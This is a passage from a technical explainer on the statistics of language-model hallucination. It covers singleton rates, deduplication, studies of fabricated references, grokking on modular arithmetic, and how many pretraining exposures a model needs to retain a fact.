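$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr}\left(1-\frac{1}{365}\right) + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where sr is the singleton rate and *N* is now the number of training examples. The 1/365 is the success rate of a blind guess. With a billion examples and ten expected exposures per birthday, the error rate is below 0.05%.

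When facts recur, a model no longer has to generate falsehoods to predict accurately. At ten expected exposures, facts missing from the training data make up only 0.005% of the source, so a model can set aside that much probability for unseen claims and otherwise repeat facts from its training data. This does not show that a neural network trained in the usual way will store the facts, because the upper bounds apply to algorithms that are designed to memorise and have no storage limit.

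### Copies and independent repeats

The calculation in the table requires repeats to be independent. A second newspaper that reports a birth from its own enquiries might just as easily have reported a different birth, whereas a website that copies the first newspaper's article can only repeat the facts in it. Copies therefore reduce the number of singletons without adding any facts to the corpus.

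If a type has 1,000 equally common facts and 3,000 independent statements about them, about 950 of the facts will appear, and about 149 of those will appear only once. The table shows how copying the statements or deleting some of them affects the singleton rate.

| Corpus | Statements | Singletons | Singleton rate | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent statements | 3,000 | 149 | 5% | 5% |
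| Every statement copied once | 6,000 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| Copies then deleted | 3,000 | 149 | 5% | 5% |
| Only one statement kept per fact | 950 | 950 | 100% | 5% |

The missing mass is the same in all four rows because neither copying nor deletion changes which facts the corpus contains. Deleting only the copies makes the singleton rate a good estimate of the missing mass again. Deleting independent repeats as well raises the rate to 100%, which would wrongly suggest that the source consists almost entirely of facts the corpus lacks.

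Real deduplication removes pages or passages with matching text, so its effect lies between the last two rows. It correctly deletes copied articles, but it may also delete independent statements with the same wording, which is likely for short, formulaic records such as birth notices and catalogue entries. It usually keeps differently worded accounts of the same event. A singleton rate from a deduplicated corpus can therefore be too high for some types of fact and about right for others.

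Deduplication also has a second effect, unrelated to the floor. In the last row, the model sees each fact once instead of three times on average, so it may store fewer facts.

### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns varied how often facts were repeated. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. The training data came from IMDb, a film database, and each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers copied each record a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, a power law with an adjustable shape. They then sampled 10,000 records with replacement from the enlarged set. Because they copied before sampling, this only made some records more common in the source, and the draws remained independent.

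Each model then generated as many records as it had trained on. The share of false records rose with the singleton rate, reaching about 50% when every record was a singleton. The theorem would require nearly 100% from a perfectly calibrated model in that case. These models could stay below that level without violating the theorem because they became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose.

Missing mass may not explain all of the improvement at low singleton rates. Because the sample is fixed at 10,000 records, a lower singleton rate also means fewer distinct records. A weak model like a bigram model can produce a false record by starting with one film and switching to another at a shared detail, such as the director. It has fewer chances to do so when there are fewer films.

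Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned (further trained) four existing transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on invented biographies. The researchers used 10,000 distinct biographies with seven details each, written in four templates, and the singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured hallucination in biographies the models wrote freely and, separately, errors in completing prompts such as a person's name followed by "'s birthday is". Models trained with lower singleton rates learned faster, hallucinated less and completed prompts more accurately.

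The researchers held the singleton rate fixed when they gave some examples extra weight to worsen calibration. In the bigram models, they counted a chosen set of records twice, and the drop in hallucination disappeared as the set grew to include all the data. Copying the whole corpus doubles every count, which leaves a bigram model's probabilities unchanged.

Among the transformers, the best-documented case is T5-small at a singleton rate of 27.65%. The researchers trained it normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, and errors on prompts stayed about level. In an ordinary run, errors on prompts kept falling slowly, but hallucination stayed high.

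The timing that worked depended on the architecture. For the two T5 models, which use one network for the input and another for the output, extra weight helped only at the end of training. For the two GPT-2 models, which use a single network for both, it helped only at the start, where it cut hallucination by 8–10%. At the end, it made their hallucination worse. Most large language models now use the GPT-2 type of design, so the smaller figure is more relevant to them. Extra weight at both stages did not help any of the models.

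Miao and Kearns conclude that developers should not deduplicate everything by default. Their experiments support a narrower claim. Uneven copying made the models write familiar records more often and make unseen claims less often, so a larger share of their free writing was true, but it did not supply any missing facts. They warn that such a model may keep producing the favoured examples. They also suggest that repeating singletons might work better than repeating examples chosen at random, but they did not test this.

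### When it pays to store a fact seen once

The 2024 bound covers facts the model never saw. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a complementary result on how much accuracy a learner loses by failing to memorise facts it saw once. In his classification setting, a learner sees *n* labelled items, some repeatedly, and must label further items from the same source. It can't work out an item's label from the others, and it doesn't know in advance which items are common.

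An item seen once may have a frequency of around 1/*n*, in which case it has a fair chance of coming up again. Or it may be so rare that it almost certainly won't. The learner can't tell these apart from a single sighting, so it has to consider the average case. Feldman proves that, on average,

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{singletons the learner mislabels}), \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

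where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen item. The fraction is the average frequency of items that have appeared exactly once, so it measures how often a forgotten singleton will cause an error later.

Feldman gives a long-tailed example with 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the samples are singletons, meaning items that appear only once. Each singleton the learner fails to memorise lowers its accuracy by about 0.47/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples. With ten possible labels, a learner that only guesses on singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%. The general version of the theorem also covers items seen more than once. In the same example, forgetting an item seen twice lowers accuracy by about 1.1/*n*, and forgetting one seen ten times lowers it by about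 9/*n*, so repetition makes a fact more worth storing.

Memorising singletons may be pointless if no items have frequencies near 1/*n*. Suppose every item is either very common or has a frequency below 1/(2*n*²). There may be many singletons, but ignoring all of them increases the model's error by at most 1/*n* in total. Posts about lunch are probably close to this case. The sandwich a stranger ate last Tuesday is unlikely to come up again, so a model gains almost nothing by remembering it, although the floor for lunches stays high because there are so many such posts.

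By contrast, when every fact of a type has ten expected exposures, a singleton is a common fact that happened to appear only once in the sample. Forgetting it adds 10/*n* to the expected error, about twenty times as much as in the long-tailed example. Such singletons are rare, but storing them is worthwhile if the goal is accuracy.

Feldman's theorem is about the best strategy for a classifier, so it does not show that pretraining will follow that strategy. There is some evidence that memorisation matters in practice. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from image datasets significantly lowered the accuracy of the resulting models. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples may help a model handle new combinations of them. Kalai and Vempala suggest Feldman's work as a starting point for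 a hallucination bound based on accuracy instead of calibration.

### Fabricated references

If references do recur, the floor can't explain why language models invent so many of them. Kalai and Vempala accept this and suggest other causes, such as limited capacity. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which should appear on several web pages. The chatbots gave three different titles with three different dates, all wrong.

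Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared the accuracy of references with how often other papers had cited them. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to suggest five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, then checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

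Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). The midpoint of the rise on a fitted curve was around 90 citations, and above about 1,250 the model reproduced references almost word for word. The exact thresholds are uncertain because they come from about 80 papers that the model chose, many of them very well known.

A paper with 90 citations appears in about 90 reference lists. Even if a corpus included only a tenth of them, the chance of missing the paper would be about *e*<sup>−9</sup>, or 0.01%. The floor for such papers is therefore practically zero, yet the model often got their details wrong. This supports Kalai and Vempala's view that fabricated references have another cause. It also shows that a real model can make frequent errors even when the floor is low.

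Part of the explanation is that the facts in a reference do not recur equally often. People mention a paper's title and first author in blog posts and lectures, but page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. Niimi found that titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until about 1,000 citations. Page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers.

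Publication years did not fit this pattern, since their accuracy had almost no relation to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a plausible year for the topic. The prompt, a request for recent papers that included a sample record dated 2023, may also have influenced the years. The model gave 2023 in all four of the faulty references that Niimi analyses in detail.

A model can also confuse similar facts despite repetition. One of the faulty references combined author names from a famous 2014 paper, "Generative adversarial nets", and its 2020 successor, which had 19,612 citations, with a title that belongs to neither. More exposures would probably not have helped much, because the model seems to have learned both papers and mixed them up.

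Other studies find the same advantage for well-known work. In *GhostCite* (2026), the references that models produced most consistently across repeated runs were to famous papers. The share of fabricated references rose with the publication year the model gave, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. The exception for new publications, which have had little time to accumulate mentions, fits the 2025 figure but not the 2000 figure, since papers from 2000 have had decades to accumulate them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that when non-existent references in published papers and preprints named real people as authors, those people tended to be unusually productive and highly cited, as we would expect if models fill gaps with familiar names.

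In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and lead author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which they attribute to the models' heavy reliance on memory. This gap is harder to interpret because search engines also index new papers less completely. GPT-5's accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, although both years were after its stated knowledge cutoff, so memory can't explain that drop.

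If errors on references have no statistical floor, better models should make fewer of them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references in short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The two models may have had different training data, so the improvement can't be credited to architecture or training method alone. None of these studies tested the claim directly, because none counted how often each reference appears in a model's training text.

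## Why facts that follow a rule are a separate case

Repetition lowers the error floor because it leaves fewer facts out of the training text. Rules don't reduce the number of missing facts. There are about 80 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, so any corpus will lack nearly all the comparisons between them, and almost every comparison it does contain will appear only once. A model can still get nearly all of them right if it has learned the rule for comparing numbers.

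The Good-Turing estimate works as well for number comparisons as for birthdays, and a calibrated model will put a lot of weight on comparisons missing from its data. But Kalai and Vempala's proof that nearly all of this weight falls on falsehoods needs the regularity assumption, under which every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. That assumption fails once a model has learned how comparison works, because the unseen claim that 572 is less than 120,523 is then almost certainly true and its reverse almost certainly false. Kalai and Vempala therefore exclude systematic facts from the theorem. They add that mistakes on such facts may not count as hallucinations, since people often class them as reasoning or arithmetic errors.

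### A rule and a table of the same size

To add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 modulo 113, we subtract 113 from their total if it is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. If a training set contains about 4,550 sums, each drawn independently at random, it will cover about 30% of the pairs. About 70% of its sums will be singletons, meaning they appear only once, and this correctly estimates the share of pairs that are missing.

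Suppose we replace each of the 12,769 answers with a number picked at random from 0 to 112. The coverage and the singleton rate stay the same, but the unseen answers can no longer be worked out from the training examples. A learner that memorises every training example can only guess at the other 70% of pairs, with a 1 in 113 chance of being right each time, so its overall error rate is 69.4%. On the original table, a learner that finds the rule makes no errors.

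| | Random table | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs missing from the training data | 70% | 70% |
| Singleton rate | 70% | 70% |
| Best accuracy on the missing pairs | 0.9% | 100% |
| Bits needed to store every answer | about 87,000 | under 700 |

The last row compares how many bits each table takes to store. One answer out of 113 takes log<sub>2</sub> 113 = 6.82 bits, so a random table of 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, and there is almost never a shorter way to describe it. The rule fits into the nine characters "(a+b)%113", or 72 bits at eight bits per character, if the machine already has addition and remainders built in. If the learner sees the numbers only as 113 unlabelled symbols, it must also learn which symbol stands for which number, which takes at most log<sub>2</sub>(113!), or about 612 bits.

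Learning a table that follows a rule also takes far less data. A learner that knows the table is addition modulo 113, but not which number each symbol stands for, can fill in the whole table from 112 sums, less than 1% of the total. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 identifies the symbol for zero, and the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 2 and so on up to 1 + 111 link all the other symbols in a chain. Seeing 12,768 entries of the random table, by contrast, gives the learner no information about the last one.

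### Small networks that learned modular arithmetic

The calculation shows that a rule can be found, but a neural network could still memorise its training examples without learning the rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) tested this with small transformers trained on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. They gave the network each number as an unlabelled symbol, so it had no digits to work with.

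In one run, the researchers trained a network on half of all the division problems. It answered these almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but it showed very little sign of solving the other half until about 100,000 steps and needed nearly a million to solve them almost perfectly. The researchers called this late jump "grokking". Smaller training sets made the wait longer. In a task that combined rearrangements of five objects, removing another 1% of the data increased the typical wait by 40–50% when the network had 25–30% of the table.

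In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) then worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. It soon fitted all its training sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen 70% rose to nearly 100%.

The network adds by rotation. It converts each input to an angle on a circle, combines the two angles using trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

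$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the correct answer. With a single value of *k*, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 for a reliable choice. With all five values weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output and confirmed that it depends on these five frequencies. Deleting any one of the five greatly increased the loss, whereas deleting everything else reduced it by 70%.

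The jump in accuracy was less sudden than it looked. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation method, while its loss on unseen sums hardly changed. Accuracy rose only when the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering. *Progress measures* describes only one family of networks, however, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which other training settings produced mechanisms other than rotation.

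In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues explain why a network would abandon a table that already fits its data. Their explanation relies on weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large parameters. They trained networks on random answers to measure how large the parameters must be for memorising. The more examples a network had to memorise, the larger its parameters had to be to give answers with the same confidence, whereas the rule needed parameters of the same size however many examples there were. This pattern matches the comparison of the two tables, although parameter size is not the same as bits.

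If this is right, memorising should require smaller weights when there are fewer examples. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had already learned the rule and training them further on a small part of the table. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. A language model might likewise memorise a handful of examples of an obscure rule without learning the rule, although this experiment involved only tiny networks. The explanation is also incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run by Power and colleagues.

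### When a model misses the rule

The absence of a statistical floor means only that some learner could avoid the errors. A particular model may still make them, and Kalai and colleagues include a separate term for this, which they call "poor models". Let opt(*G*) be the lowest error rate that any model of a given design *G* can achieve when it judges whether answers are valid. If each question has exactly one correct answer among *C* choices, then any model of that design must satisfy

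$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(G).$$

A trigram model, for instance, can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of". It judges the two no better than a coin flip, so the bound on its error is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Repeating both sentences a million times in the training text would not reduce this error.

A model can also perform poorly because training fails to find a solution that its design allows. This probably happened in some of the experiments by Power and colleagues. When the rule was *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, their networks never generalised within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. They memorised the training data, so they probably had enough room for the answers. "To such a model, the data is effectively random," the researchers write. Longer training might have helped, since the division run needed far more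 than 100,000 steps to generalise.

Counting letters is a more familiar example. Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

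Counting the letters in DEEPSEEK is difficult partly because language models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K. A model can't count the letters in a chunk unless it has learned how the chunk is spelled. R1 got round this by writing the letters out separately. Assuming the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is the better model for this task. They think any mismatch between the question and the training text is a less important factor, because reasoning models succeed.

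A fact can follow from a rule and still be as unpredictable in practice as a stranger's birthday. For example, a coded message and its key determine the decrypted text, but if the code is secure, nobody without the key can work out that text in a reasonable time. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of computational hardness as another source of error.

### How language models do arithmetic

A language model could memorize the answers to small sums instead of learning a rule for addition. There are about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers with a total of 1,000 or less, and a complete table of the answers would take about 5 million bits, which is very little for a model with billions of parameters. So it is an open question whether a model calculates such sums or looks them up.

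Some early evidence suggested that memory played a part in how models do arithmetic. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that models were more accurate on arithmetic questions when the numbers in them were more common in the pretraining text, whereas a calculator's accuracy doesn't depend on how common the numbers are. But the finding doesn't prove that the models stored whole sums, because seeing a number more often also gives a model more practice at whatever method it is learning.

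In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024 (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J). They gave the models arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" and identified which neurons (individual units of the network) affected the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the second half of the network were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

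Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Several patterns together can determine the answer, though no single one does. Suppose one neuron raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another raises the probability of results that end in 8, and a third raises the probability of results from 130 to 165. The correct answer, 158, is the only number whose probability all three raise.

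The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a single algorithm.

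A bag of heuristics is still enough to break the regularity assumption, because the patterns apply to sums the model has never seen. But it is less reliable than a proper rule. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristics on average than those it got right, but these gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. They had expected the model to fail on problems with too few matching heuristics. The findings may not apply to every model. Llama 3 processes each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and a model that processes digits separately might learn something closer to the column-by-column method people use.

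Arithmetic also seems to depend on some of the same parts of a model as memorised text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), researchers edited a model's weights to suppress the text it had memorised. The edit also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, but general logical reasoning mostly survived. In one sample, the original model counted up in tens as 008, 018, 028, while the edited model wrote 008, 019, 029. This doesn't show that the model stores sums one by one, but it is consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' account, since heuristics for narrow ranges of numbers are specialised in much the same way as individual memories.

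In these studies, models answer immediately. Written reasoning makes the task easier by breaking an unfamiliar problem into familiar pieces. To add two long numbers column by column, a model needs only the sums of two digits with or without a carried 1. There are 200 such cases, and all are likely to be very common in training text. Errors can still accumulate. If each column is right 99.9% of the time, a 20-column sum will be right about 98% of the time. A model can also use a calculator.

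Current models can work out much harder facts that appear nowhere in their training text. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain systems of polynomials can be inverted. Levent Alpöge found it in July 2026 using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. These results show that the missing mass doesn't limit what a model can get right when the answer follows from what it has learned, though they don't measure how reliably the same models add numbers in a single step.

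### Facts that are partly predictable

Many facts fall between birthdays and sums. Suppose the data leave several possible answers to a question, with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on. If a model writes each answer with its correct probability, it is right only when the answer it happens to write is also the true one. Its error rate is therefore

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

| Unseen fact | What the data suggest | Error rate |
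|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday | 365 equally likely dates | 99.7% |
| A birthday, given the person's star sign | about 30 equally likely dates | 96.7% |
| Lunch for a person of fixed habits | the usual lunch, with 90% probability | 19% |
| A sum modulo 113, once the rule is known | one certain answer | 0% |

Knowing the star sign rules out more than 90% of the dates but barely reduces the error rate, because so many dates remain. Habit helps much more because it points to a single likely answer. A model that always wrote the usual lunch would be wrong only 10% of the time instead of 19%, but it would be miscalibrated, because it would never mention what the person eats on other days.

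Kalai and Vempala call people with such habits "predictable eaters" and say that a model might hallucinate less if there were many of them. Their theorem allows for only some differences between unseen claims, through a factor *r*, which is the ratio of the most likely unseen claim's probability to the average. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, an average unseen claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A habitual lunch with a 90% chance then makes *r* about 900,000. This raises the term that the bound subtracts for true claims from 0.0003 to 270, which makes the bound useless.

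Since *r* depends on the single most likely claim, one predictable eater is enough to cause this, even if a million other people in the corpus choose their lunches at random. The actual error rate would hardly change. Anyone applying the theorem therefore has to leave out the predictable cases first.

### Plausible claims that nobody has confirmed

Scientific hypotheses are another case in between. Uzunoglu and colleagues treat them as candidate claims whose probability of being true is between α and β. A true candidate that a model writes counts as a discovery. Discoveries, like hallucinations, come from the missing mass.

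Their theorems limit the rate of discovery from both sides. If we ignore small terms for sample size and rare truths, and assume that the model's probabilities keep candidates apart from claims in the data, the expected rate satisfies

$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,(\text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration}) \;\le\; \text{discovery rate} \;\le\; \beta\,(\text{singleton rate} + \text{miscalibration}),$$

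where ρ is the share of the model's unseen claims that are not plausible candidates. With a singleton rate of 0.20, miscalibration of 0.05, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, the model should make discoveries in between 2.25% and 12.5% of what it writes. If ρ is 1, the lower limit is zero, because the model's new claims are all arbitrary.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on materials from a 2024 copy of a public database and tested them on materials that first appeared in the 2025 copy. A model received a material's chemical elements, some of its properties and a description of its structure with the elements removed, and had to give the exact formula. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 21.3% of materials when its training data had no singletons and on 27.8% when the data was all singletons. More reasoning before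 each answer raised the success rate but did not change the trend.

The success rate also depended on how much information the model received. When gpt-oss-20b received only the list of elements, its success rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. Better hints concentrate a model's guesses on fewer formulas, much as knowing a person's habits narrows the guesses about what they had for lunch.

On unseen materials from the same 2024 copy, both correct and incorrect new formulas became more common as the singleton rate rose. On the newer materials, 98–99% of the model's output was new whatever the singleton rate, and a higher rate increased the share that was correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues say the results differ because the newer materials have a different mix of elements, so the theorem's prediction about the amount of new output need not apply to them.

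When the researchers went through the second-stage training data three or five times instead of once, the discovery rate no longer rose with the singleton rate. The extra passes also made calibration worse, especially for the data with the most singletons. This fits the theory, under which extra singletons bring fewer extra discoveries if miscalibration rises with the singleton rate. The extra passes did improve results when singletons were rare.

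The experiments define "singleton" more loosely than the theorem does. For materials, a singleton is a set of elements, rather than a single fact, that appears once in the training data. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, count as the same set because both contain only hydrogen and oxygen. A higher singleton rate therefore usually means that the training data covers a wider range of chemistry, which could itself explain the improvement.

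To test this, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 sets of elements, and the discovery rate still rose with the singleton rate. But raising the singleton rate also gave the remaining sets of elements more examples each. At a singleton rate of zero, every set had two examples. At 40%, the highest rate tested, 4,000 sets had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. The gain could have come partly from these larger sets, which give a model more chances to learn how materials made from the same elements differ.

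The scoring also makes it hard to tell how many of the failures were really false. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the formula in the database, so a different material that met all the requirements would have counted as a hallucination, even if someone could make it.

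## How many exposures a fact takes in practice

A model can't derive an arbitrary fact from a rule, so it has to store the fact from the text. The memorising algorithms behind the upper bounds can do this after one reading. But real models learn by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts their parameters to lower the loss, and they usually need many more readings.

### Invented facts in known numbers

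Researchers can control the number of exposures by inventing facts and inserting them into the training text. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did this with 2,048 facts, one of them about a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200–300 short documents in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. The researchers mixed these into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. They tested the models on each fact with five multiple-choice questions, which had four options each and never appeared in training.

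Accuracy on the English questions rose from 34% with no exposures to 96%. It climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

Four-choice questions are easier than open ones, because a model can guess and never has to produce the answer itself. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest with the 34% success rate it had at the start. Its accuracy is then

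$$k + 0.34\,(1-k),$$

so a score of 65% means that it knows only about 47% of the facts. When Gaber and colleagues used invented people with common names instead, accuracy started at 60% and levelled off at about 87%. By the same formula, these models ended up knowing about 68% of the facts, compared with 94% for the first set. The researchers suspect that the model confused some of the invented people with real ones, or that the questions were worse.

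The plateau may be partly due to a shortage of new wordings. Each fact has about 250 documents, so 1,000 exposures use each document about four times, while 100 exposures come mostly from different documents.

The exposures were also close together. Each training step processes a batch of text and then adjusts the model's parameters once. Models of this size trained for 4,600 steps, so a fact with 1,000 exposures came up about once every five steps. In a run of 400,000 steps, which is more typical of a model with several billion parameters, 1,000 exposures would be 400 steps apart. If models forget between exposures, they may learn less from 1,000 exposures spread that far apart.

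Exposures to a fact in one language did little to help models answer questions about it in another. In the models trained on English and Arabic, such an exposure helped only about 1% as much as one in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was about 6%.

### What each exposure adds

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how individual exposures affected larger models. They resumed ordinary pretraining of partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but replaced a little of the text with passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times word for word, and some in ten different paraphrases, with 100 steps between appearances. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the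 model gave to correct endings for sentences about the passages.

Each exposure raised the probability almost immediately, but part of the gain then faded. The first exposure to a passage added the most. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but versions trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than versions trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that models trained on more text know more facts because more facts appear often enough in their training data, not because the models learn each fact faster.

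To describe the fading, let *R* be the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after its peak. The measurements roughly followed

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

For paraphrased passages in the middle version of the larger model, *a* was 0.23 on reworded test sentences. If the logarithm is base 10, which fits the gains still present about 1,000 steps after the last exposure, each tenfold increase in elapsed time removes 23% of the original gain. A model that still had the whole gain after one step would have 31% of it after 1,000 steps and none after about 22,000. In a run of 400,000 steps, a fact that appears once at a random point has about a 95% chance of appearing more than 22,000 steps before the end.

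Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which the model never learns the fact, however long pretraining lasts. This remains a hypothesis. A straight line on a logarithmic time scale eventually reaches zero, whereas the power law they use to describe forgetting only approaches it. Their runs ended long before the predicted zero, so the results can't distinguish the two. They also measured probabilities rather than answers, and the right answer's probability can rise a lot without becoming the highest.

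Banaei and colleagues measured an average gain of about 0.022 nats per token for each copy of a document. At that rate, Ines Maddern's date would take about 237 exposures to gain the 5.21 nats it needs to reach a probability of 1/2. This rough estimate falls within the steep part of Gaber and colleagues' curve, but the agreement may be luck, since a date may not gain at the average rate and the gain was measured only up to 32 copies. The estimate is also consistent with Lu and Zhang's finding that their small networks rarely learned facts from natural text that appeared eight times or fewer.

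### Why one exposure leaves so little trace

The first reason is that one document has very little influence on a training step. In Chang and colleagues' main runs, each step used a batch of 2,048 sequences, and an inserted passage filled part of one sequence, so it made up less than 0.05% of the batch's text. When the researchers reduced the batch to 128 sequences, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the gains also faded faster.

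Later steps can then undo the change. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, give a formula for how one piece of training text affects the loss on another:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\,\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi,u).$$

Here Φ measures how much the loss on the remembered text changes with each parameter, and *u* is the other text's contribution to the parameter update. If the cosine is positive, the update also helps the model predict the remembered text. If it is zero, the update has no effect on that text, and if it is negative, the model forgets some of it.

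Eichin and colleagues applied the formula to Pythia, a family of open models, and give the most detailed results for the version with 1 billion parameters. For text that the model had memorised and that appeared more than five times in training, the cosine with the rest of the training text was negative for most of the run. This means that training on other text repeatedly weakened the model's memory of the passage, and seeing the passage again restored it. For text that appeared five times or fewer, the cosine averaged about zero, whether or not the model had memorised it.

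This need not conflict with the fading that Chang and colleagues saw after a single exposure, because the two studies looked at different kinds of text. Eichin and colleagues chose their memorised examples from text that the finished model could still reproduce, so those memories had already survived training. The model had little to forget of the rare text it had not memorised. Eichin and colleagues also simulated the updates at saved stages of training instead of tracking the real ones, and used only 32 sequences of each kind.

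In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed interference more directly. They trained networks, by default with 44 million parameters, on invented biographies giving six facts about each person, such as birth date and employer. When they continued training on new people only, recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the network had learned much about the new ones. The network's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, barely changed, and a simpler network without attention forgot in the same way. The damage therefore seems to occur in the feed-forward layers, which store associations between names and facts.

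Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. Ordinary pretraining does not switch this suddenly from one set of facts to another, so new facts probably interfere with old ones more gradually.

A third difficulty is that a single exposure gives only one wording of the fact. Suppose Maddern's obituary reads, "Ines Maddern, who taught at the village school for forty years, was born on 9 November." Training on this sentence makes 9 November more likely after those words, but the sentence alone does not show that the date depends on her name and not on the village school. A question like "When is Ms Maddern's birthday?" has little in common with the sentence, so the model may fail to answer it even if it can complete the sentence. Differently worded statements of the fact would share little except her name, the mention of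 her birth and the date, so training on several of them would strengthen the link between these.

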